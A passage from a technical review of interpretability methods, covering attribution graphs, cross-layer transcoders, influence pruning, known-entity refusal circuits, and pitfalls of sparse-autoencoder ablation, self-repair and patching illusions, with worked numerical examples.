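where w is a virtual weight. It adds up every direct route from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder row, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. This is activation times gradient again, with the target's pre-activation as the output. Since nothing nonlinear remains between the two features, the product is exact within the local replacement model.

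The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Suppose feature T has a threshold of 2 and five inputs.

| Input to T | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge | Share of absolute input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Feature Q | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Feature R | 4 | −0.25 | −1.0 | 20% |
| Input token | | | 0.5 | 10% |
| Error term | | | 0.3 | 6% |

The edges sum to 3.0, which is above the threshold, so T has an activation of 3.0. Removing Q would bring the sum to zero and switch T off. Removing P, which is more than three times as active as Q, would lower T only to 2.8. Removing R would raise T to 4.0.

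The sum is T's value before its threshold is applied. If some other change lowered the sum from 3.0 to 1.9, T's activation would fall to zero, which the edges alone do not predict.

### Pruning by influence on the output

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each one influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into its target, as in the last column of the table. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If N is the matrix of shares, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

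$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is its total for the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

If T is the only node in the example with an edge to the output, and we ignore whatever feeds P, Q and R, then T has an influence of 1, Q has 0.60, R 0.20, the input token 0.10, the error term 0.06 and P 0.04. Default pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total, so it keeps only T and Q here. P is pruned first because it has the least influence, even though it is the most active feature in the graph.

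R disappears as well, although removing it would change T by a third. Using absolute values at least treats suppressing and promoting edges alike. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, which would give R no influence. Influence also measures a share of the input rather than an effect. If inputs of +10 and −10 cancelled out, each would receive a large share, even though removing both would change nothing.

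To check the influence measure, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and recorded how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of these changes best, the feature's direct edge to the output was second, and activation was worst. A multi-step graph therefore adds information that neither the activation nor a direct reading of the decoder weights provides.

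Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes. The remaining graph explains only part of the output, because many of its paths start at error terms, which have no inputs or labels. The usual measure of how much it explains is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error term. On one prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues report scores of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones. Completeness is a more lenient measure that gives partial credit to paths that include some error. The two had almost equal completeness on that prompt, at 0.80 and 0.78.

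Replications on open models also favour cross-layer transcoders. A joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations reports that the cross-layer versions generally beat per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Surprisingly, the review also found that further training brought the predictions of a per-layer replacement model for GPT-2 closer to the original model's without making its graph more complete. Its replacement score, which measures this completeness, fell slightly from 0.723 to 0.705.

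On unusual prompts, error terms can dominate the graph. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Ameisen and colleagues could see that refusal features were active later in the prompt, but could not trace what had activated them.

### Large weights between features that never meet

Part of each virtual weight is the same on every prompt. It is the dot product of the target's encoder row with the sum of the source's decoder directions at the layers in between. In principle, one could list these weights for the whole dictionary and use them to work out how the model behaves in general, without running any prompts.

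The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has some nonzero weight, and some of the weights are large by accident. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 features and checked which of their connections had both ends active on the same token at least once in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. These connections might still matter in rare texts, but most of them probably have no effect on what the model does.

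Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weight by an average of the source's activation, in which tokens count in proportion to the target's activation:

$$V_{s \to t}^{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

Suppose the target has activations of 0, 0, 2 and 4 on four tokens.

| Source feature | Activations on the same tokens | Virtual weight | Corrected weight |
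|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 1, 0, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Unrelated | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Suppressor | 3, 2, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature, as intended, and leaves the helper. It also removes the suppressor, whose activity may be the reason the target is off on the first two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction handles inhibition badly. They also found that it gave high values to many connections with extremely small weights, so the ranking depended heavily on which features are active together and less on the weights.

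The corrected list was much easier to interpret for the game-name feature. Restricting the dictionary to a narrow task also helped. Most connections made sense among features active on two-digit addition problems. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5.

### One activation, edges of both signs

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the graph's features by hand into "supernodes" of features with similar roles and found two main paths.

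One path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and leads to features that promote sports in general, including basketball and football. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and leads to features related to basketball. The basketball features have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football". A basketball feature's activation is a single positive number, but it contributes positively to one word and negatively to the other.

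The model chooses a sport through both paths, with the first raising the scores of several sports and the second separating one from the rest. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the output but had comparatively little effect on the other group, as expected of parallel paths. A list of active features would include both groups but would not show that one of them lowers football's score.

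Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found that single features in GPT-2 promoted some outputs and suppressed others. It studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted years above about 12 and suppressed earlier ones. Another feature, which contributed only when the starting year was between 06 and 14, promoted endings from 10 to about 30 and suppressed larger ones.

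The strongest feature also had a misleading activation profile. In the texts that activated it most, it fired just before later dates, which suggests that it compares two years. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the endings it promoted hardly changed, and it would promote 62 even after 90. They had selected the feature on a prompt with a starting year of 11, where promoting large numbers looks much the same as promoting numbers larger than the last one. Their analysis covered only direct effects on the output, so the feature could still contribute to a real comparison through other features.

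### The known-entity circuit

Some negative edges are central to a mechanism. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers asked the model to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays. No well-known athlete has that name, and Haiku replied that it could not find a record of such an athlete.

In the graph, the refusal traces back to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any question put to the assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers have negative edges to the "can't answer" group. That group becomes inactive or much weaker, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

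Suppose the default input to a "can't answer" feature is 5. For Batkin, nothing reduces that input, so the feature has an activation of 5. For Jordan, a known-person feature with an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of −2 contributes −6. The total is −1, so the "can't answer" feature is off, and an ordinary graph would miss the suppression because it includes only active features.

An edge of −6 would be one of the largest in the graph, but the graph includes only active features, so the edge has no target node. If the known-person feature only suppressed the refusal, it would have no outgoing edges and therefore zero influence, and pruning would remove it. The graph for "Basketball" would show how the model produced the sport but not why it did not refuse. Ablating the "can't answer" feature on the Jordan prompt would not reveal the mechanism either, because that feature is already off.

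The researchers found it by comparing the two prompts and adding any feature that was active on at least one of them. This works when someone already suspects which contrast matters. Otherwise, tens of millions of inactive features are candidates. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that a single ablation would switch on. In the example, ablating the known-person feature would find the "can't answer" feature.

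Interventions supported most of the proposed circuit. Raising the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Lowering them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were strong compared with the features' natural activations, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

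The same features can have a decisive effect even when only weakly active. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though much less so than for Jordan, and they had negative edges to the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name groups. Suppressing these known-entity features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to turn off the refusal even though the model lacked the answer. A list sorted by activation could easily have left these features out.

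### Perturbing the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions by changing features in the original model. They change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold those outputs at the changed values, and run the model forward from the last layer in the range. Adding the feature's direction at every layer without holding the outputs fixed could count its effect twice, since the change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next. Attention patterns stay frozen in these tests too.

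The usual intervention in "Circuit Tracing" multiplies each activation in a group of features by −1. An activation of 4 becomes −4, which is twice the change that ablation would make by setting it to 0. Some groups needed a factor of −5, which makes a change six times as large as ablation. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Intervening on the group for putting an A in the second position had only a minor effect at −1 and a clear one at −5. That group contained a single feature, while the group for an initial D contained six.

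Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strong interventions are necessary because each one captures only part of a mechanism. Other features and the error terms may carry the same information, and holding the MLP outputs fixed blocks some indirect effects. These explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that a successful test at −5, like any steering beyond the normal range, shows what effects the direction can have, not how much the feature contributed on the prompt.

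A second weakness of the tests is that, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both follow from the same fixed weights. The informative predictions are about effects further downstream. If the graph shows one feature exciting a second, which excites a third, intervening on the first tests only the link between the second and third. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers in their case studies and generally reported the one with the largest effect.

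Some results were still quite specific. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, so the last digit was wrong but the size was about right. Suppressing features for approximate size affected the size paths but not the last-digit path. The last digits were less predictable. The 8 in 98 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, when the same pattern, using 6 + 6, predicts 92.

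In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in the features downstream. The rank correlation between the influence the graphs predicted and the measured change was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse. Part of this agreement presumably comes from direct effects that were almost certain to match.

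They also compared the two models as a whole by making the same change in each and tracking its effects through the layers. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The smallest error possible at that similarity is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so the changes were about the right size and differed mainly in direction. After several more layers the match was much worse, especially in size. This may be because the original model rescales its hidden state after a change, while the local replacement model's normalisation is frozen. Larger dictionaries did not solve the problem and were slightly less faithful in some tests.

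### Correct outputs by a shorter route

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how many steps a computation takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows this in a toy network whose true circuit is known. The network takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

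A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output perfectly, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. According to an earlier write-up on LessWrong, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show one step, although the network takes two. Ablating the network's second-layer neuron destroys the answer, so the absence of active features in that layer is not evidence of whether the layer matters.

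The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. A feature that is already active can write to another layer without increasing the penalty much, because the penalty depends on the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one doubles that length, whereas four separate features would each add a full penalty.

There are signs of the same bias in language models. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, whereas with per-layer transcoders it was spread evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits,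 and some of the shift to early layers occurs because cross-layer transcoders are designed to remove repeated features. Still, it is a reason to compare both kinds of transcoder before concluding that a model skips an intermediate step.

The concern about substitutes does not apply equally to every feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely resemble single neurons. Those features, at least, seem to correspond to units in the original MLP.

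### Explaining attention

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the edges linear, but the resulting graph doesn't explain why each head attends where it does. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not the more interesting step of how the model selected that word. A feature that acts only by directing attention has no outgoing edges in such a graph, however active it is.

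Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. Like Liu and Deng, they write each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, and they list the largest terms for each head. They then calculate how much of each edge a head carries. For head h, a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the amount is

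$$f_s\, f_t\,\left(d_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, d_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where O_hV_h describes how the head transforms what it moves, and the last factor is how much attention position p_t pays to position p_s. If the attention is zero, the head carries nothing from even the most active source.

In the "Sally" example, features for names of aunts and uncles matched at both positions. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the feature on "Sally" only in its effect on the attention of selected heads. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The feature could still pass its content along as before, so the experiment isolated its effect on where the heads attended.

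On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the original graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show why Haiku chose it over A or C. The new analysis found features for correct answers that attract attention to the correct option. Suppressing these features on that option and adding them to another changed Haiku's answer to the other option.

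The clearest case of activations giving too little information came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. Haiku answers yes to the first and no to the second, and in both cases the relevant edges start from features on the word "banana". These features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. They were carried by different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' attention was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

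The number of possible routes through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using residual-stream SAEs at every layer and connecting only adjacent layers. But attribution must then pass through the original MLPs, so the edges are no longer exactly linear and may be valid only very close to the prompt. Their method also explains attention scores one position at a time, although the attention each position receives depends on the scores of the others, and it can't automatically find the important negative terms.

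Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use few attention connections. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention-mediated attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. For unmodified models, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features, hosts a tool that includes attention in its graphs.

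### When an intervention changes which features are active

These graphs assume that the same features stay active after an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on pairs of SAEs at adjacent layers of small Pythia models. The SAEs used TopK, which keeps only the k features with the highest scores. In the five public pairs, zeroing one active feature changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74–89% of cases.

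Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 6, 1.2 and 1.1. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, to 1.0. The third feature then replaces the second, so the second feature's activation drops from 1.2 to zero and the third's rises from zero to 1.1. A standard graph instead predicts that the second feature's activation falls to 1.0 and that nothing else changes. The error in this prediction is 91% as large as the actual change.

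Li calls the distance between a feature's score and the cut-off its margin. In the public pairs, when the active set changed, features that crossed the cut-off accounted on average for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. Li's *margin graph* adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including inactive features, and selects the top k again. The result is exact if the layer in between responds linearly to the intervention. On the main Pythia-70M pair, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

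The advantage shrinks when many features change at once. With all 16 active features ablated together, the margin graph's error on that pair was 0.670, slightly higher than the standard graph's 0.631. The problem is also much smaller for ReLU, where activations rise smoothly from zero. On a ReLU pair, the standard graph's error was 0.075.

The margin graph predicted activations more accurately than the standard graph, but it predicted the output less accurately. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M on a subject-verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

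The reason is the SAE's error term. When one feature replaces another, the reconstructed hidden state jumps by roughly the cut-off times the distance between their directions, even if the real hidden state has barely moved. In the public TopK pairs, the features that crossed the cut-off produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own. In the real model, the error term changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test held it fixed, so the excess reached the output.

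A feature that switches on after an intervention can therefore reflect a change in how the SAE encodes the hidden state more than a change in what the model computes. Li tested the output result on one task and one pair of SAEs, and did not test transcoders. The JumpReLU features that Ameisen and colleagues use also jump when they cross their thresholds, so their graphs may have a similar problem, but its size is unknown. If only the new activations are needed, rerunning the layer gives them exactly. It was also faster in Li's test of 48 interventions, taking 2.93 milliseconds compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

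## When ablation results mislead

Studies that compare activation with importance usually measure importance by ablation, so any flaw in the ablation distorts their conclusions about activation. A feature can have a large ablation effect just because of how its dictionary happens to divide up the hidden state, and a feature that the model relies on can have no ablation effect.

### Important features that don't come back

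In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds and checked whether the most important features reappeared. They used the middle layers of ten language models and TopK dictionaries with 64 active features per token. They measured a feature's importance by how much prediction loss rose when they zeroed it in the SAE's reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the second dictionary.

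In GPT-2, the features the model depended on most were less likely to reappear in a second run than features picked at random. About 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Qwen 2.5 7B and three sizes of Pythia gave similar results. In the two Gemma 2 models, the most important features were more likely to reappear, as one would expect. The runs shared 87% and 92% of the top 50 features but only 58% of the whole dictionary.

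The problem affects only features at the top of the list, but researchers usually select features from there. Among GPT-2's top 300 features, 60% were shared, compared with 47% in its whole dictionary.

The five badly affected models all have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the hidden state rather than large feature activations. Early MLPs produce them, and attention heads attend by default to the tokens that carry them. Because of these activations, at least 93% of the hidden-state variance in these models lies along a single direction, compared with 70–78% in the Gemma models. This also inflates reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

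### Features that cancel

Suppose a hidden state contains 12 units of the dominant direction, v. An SAE could rebuild this with one feature that points along v and has an activation of 12. It could also use two features with directions 0.6v + 0.8u and 0.6v − 0.8u, where u is any direction at right angles to v, each with an activation of 10:

$$10\,(0.6v + 0.8u) + 10\,(0.6v - 0.8u) = 12v$$

The two features contribute 6v + 8u and 6v − 8u, so their u components cancel. Zeroing the first feature leaves 6v − 8u, so the hidden state loses half of its v component and gains a u component of length 8. Zeroing both features removes v entirely without adding a u component. A second training run might use a different direction in place of u. Its features would then have a cosine of only 0.36 with those of the first run, so none would match. Both solutions satisfy TopK equally well, because it limits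 the number of active features but not the size of their activations.

Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its dictionary, but they accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation importance. Most of GPT-2's tiles were less aligned with v than the features in this example, so they needed even larger activations. If each feature had a cosine of 0.1 with v, both would need activations of 60 to supply the same 12 units together, and zeroing one would leave a stray component almost 60 long. Such features would rank high by activation, and ablation would appear to confirm their importance.

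To find the source of the damage, Delisle and Tan split each top feature's contribution into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. Removing only the perpendicular part leaves v intact, yet it did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models. Across nine models, the range was 71–107%. Figures above 100% are possible because the loss is not linear.

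This rules out the loss of v as the main cause in those four models, but it doesn't prove cancellation. Removing only the component orthogonal to v from an ordinary feature unrelated to v would also do nearly 100% of the damage, and the Gemma models scored 106% and 107%.

Removing the features together provides better evidence, because removing their parts at right angles to v should then do little harm. In Qwen, Delisle and Tan removed a group of 141 features that were relatively well aligned with v. Removing the parts along v raised the loss by 6.1, while removing the right-angle parts raised it by only 0.7. When they ablated the top 50 features one at a time, the effects of removing the right-angle parts added up to 5.1, and those of removing the parts along v added up to only 0.3. The GPT-2 results were less clear, because removing the right-angle parts as a group still did more damage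 than removing the parts along v as a group.

### Three remedies

The table gives the percentage of features with a match in a second run.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after excluding features aligned with v | Top 50 from an SAE trained without v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
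| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |

Excluding features requires no retraining. It drops every feature whose squared cosine with v is at least 0.01, which was at most 4% of any dictionary. The other method in the table, bypass, subtracts the component along v before training and adds it back after reconstruction. Bypass also reduced the reconstruction error outside v by up to 34%.

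The third remedy adds a penalty on the total size of the activations. In the example, the pair's activations sum to 20 and the single feature's activation is 12, so the penalty is smaller for the single feature. In GPT-2, adding the penalty raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. ReLU dictionaries already have such a penalty, and they shared 95–100% of their top 50 in all eight models tested.

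Attribution can mislead in the same way. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by the absolute value of activation times gradient, summed over tokens, only 12.5% of GPT-2's top 50 and none of Qwen's had a match. In Gemma 2 9B, 16% had a match with this ranking, compared with 92% with ablation.

The remedies make the rankings more reproducible, but the features they select still give limited control over behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top-50 list and patched them to switch the model between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if patching the same features from a sentence with a different non-subject noun did not change the verb. Excluding aligned features raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen.

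Even with bypass, only 44–68% of all features were shared, so massive activations also don't explain why dictionaries differ so much overall. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the overlap between runs shrinks as dictionaries get wider or more features are active per token, and grows with longer training.

Two features with matching directions may still affect a model's output differently when ablated. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this on an image model by ablating a feature, then ablating its match from a second dictionary, and comparing the changes in the model's output. It also tries combinations of several features in place of the single match, since the second dictionary may have split the original feature into parts.

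### Features that cover for each other

The opposite error is easy to construct. Let the output be

$$\min(1,\; f_1 + f_2)$$

with both activations at 1. The output is 1, and removing either feature leaves it at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Single ablations therefore score both features at zero. So does attribution, because the gradient is zero when the sum is 2. Activation is the better guide in this case, since it at least puts both features on the list. Integrated gradients also works if it raises both activations from zero together, and gives each feature a credit of 0.5. Raising one feature while the other stays at 1 gives zero again.

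A backup component can also be inactive until it is needed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. When it does, no score based only on those three values can distinguish the two.

When GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, such as "Mary" and "John", three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from a baseline of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

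Testing every pair among 300 active features would take 44,850 ablations. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They measure how much removing that set increases each candidate's ablation effect, and rank the candidates by the increase. This separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best attribution method on the intact model. The score was only 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not just picking out heads that matter more whenever the model is damaged.

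Not every circuit has a backup of this kind. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found in each of four models, searched again, and found no strong, compact replacement. The search could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

Ablating a single sparse feature often has little effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features in an aircraft classifier, one at a time and across the whole image, and no predictions changed. The features may be redundant with others, or they may do very little. Distinguishing these two explanations requires ablating several features at once.

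### Self-repair and standing opposition

In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might be expected to create redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, because removing a head's output tends to shorten the hidden state,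 and normalisation then amplifies what remains.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent self-repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. Suppose a component adds 5 to the output, and a later neuron responds to that component by subtracting 2. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 3 rather than 5. The difference looks like repair even though no backup has switched on.

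Ahmad and colleagues used true-or-false questions in four models to test whether later units act as a backup that switches on after a loss or oppose the original signal all along. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually moved these neurons from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how later units responded. A backup's response should stay flat and then rise, whereas standing opposition should change steadily. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, mostly in a nearly straight line. Of those 68, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it.

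If this account is right, the ablation result of 3 correctly measures the component's total effect, and 5 is its direct contribution. The evidence comes from one main task and from units chosen because their weights pointed to words about truth or falsity. The account also doesn't cover every case. On the two-names task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the straight-line pattern.

Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the contributions of adjacent layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. A feature can therefore be strongly active after one layer and partly erased by the next. Patrawala and colleagues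 suggest that this is why steering needs such large pushes. This is plausible, but they mainly measured whole layers, not individual features.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Ablation results also depend on the value that replaces the original activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a model's activations. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) nevertheless uses zero ablation on attention heads, because the results of mean ablation often differed little between groups of heads.

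Ahmad and colleagues compare the methods on one scale. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. The neuron distinguishes the two statements by being 1 above or 1 below the midpoint of 5. Setting it to 5 removes the distinction, and swapping in the other statement's value reverses it. Setting it to 0 puts it 5 below the midpoint, which on the true statement gives the model a "false" signal at five times the normal strength. On the false statement, it exaggerates the signal already there.

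For sparse features, mean ablation can be more artificial than zero ablation because zero is their usual value. The definitions in Guo and colleagues imply that when a feature is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing, but mean ablation turns it on slightly. Resampling, which draws a value from other text, can turn it on fully.

Delisle and Tan repeated their comparison with each method. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that had a match in a second run.

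| Model | Zero | Mean | Resampled at every token | Resampled only where active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0 | 86.5 | 73.0 | 90.0 |

In GPT-2, whether the top features look reproducible depends on the ablation method. One method replaces a feature's nonzero activation with another nonzero activation from the same feature. Massive activations vary little with the text, so a tile's nonzero activations may be similar to one another. Replacing one with another would then leave most of the cancellation intact.

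Ablation methods sometimes agree. On factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first layer's MLP ranked as the most important component under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping values between inputs, though the sizes of the effects differed.

### Hidden states the model never produces

An intervention can produce a hidden state that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often do this. They consider the change harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect behaviour, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive in normal use. To reduce the harm, they add a training term that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones.

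Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an inactive pathway can make a direction look like part of a mechanism. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output equals x and comes entirely from the third unit, because the second is always zero and the first isn't used.

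We can now patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, taking the value from a run with x = 5 and inserting it into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly because it uses the first unit's difference between the runs, which the output ignores, to change the second unit, which the output reads. This makes it look as if the direction carried the input.

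Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. They trained a direction to carry information about which name came first, once in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream. In the table, a reduction of 100% would leave the model undecided between the names.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
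|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8 | 0 |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

In one experiment, patching a single direction in an MLP had a much larger effect than patching the entire MLP. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore eliminated most of the effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. This suggests that the patch created a pathway instead of revealing an existing one.

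Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. After they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, only 20% of the patch's effect remains, so by this test the real pathway would also count as an illusion.

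That 20% assumes the shortened direction is not rescaled. The same calculation leaves 40% of the effect for the supposedly illusory direction. Rescaling the shortened directions to length one restores the full effect of both patches. The test can't separate the two directions in the toy network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not a general definition of an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the real and illusory directions.

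The two sides also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues regard a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure. They note that a 50% reduction in the logit difference can mean very little, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components doing the same job, and that three with this effect would together reliably change the answer. But even a consistent partial effect doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, and the result for the whole MLP suggests that it doesn't.

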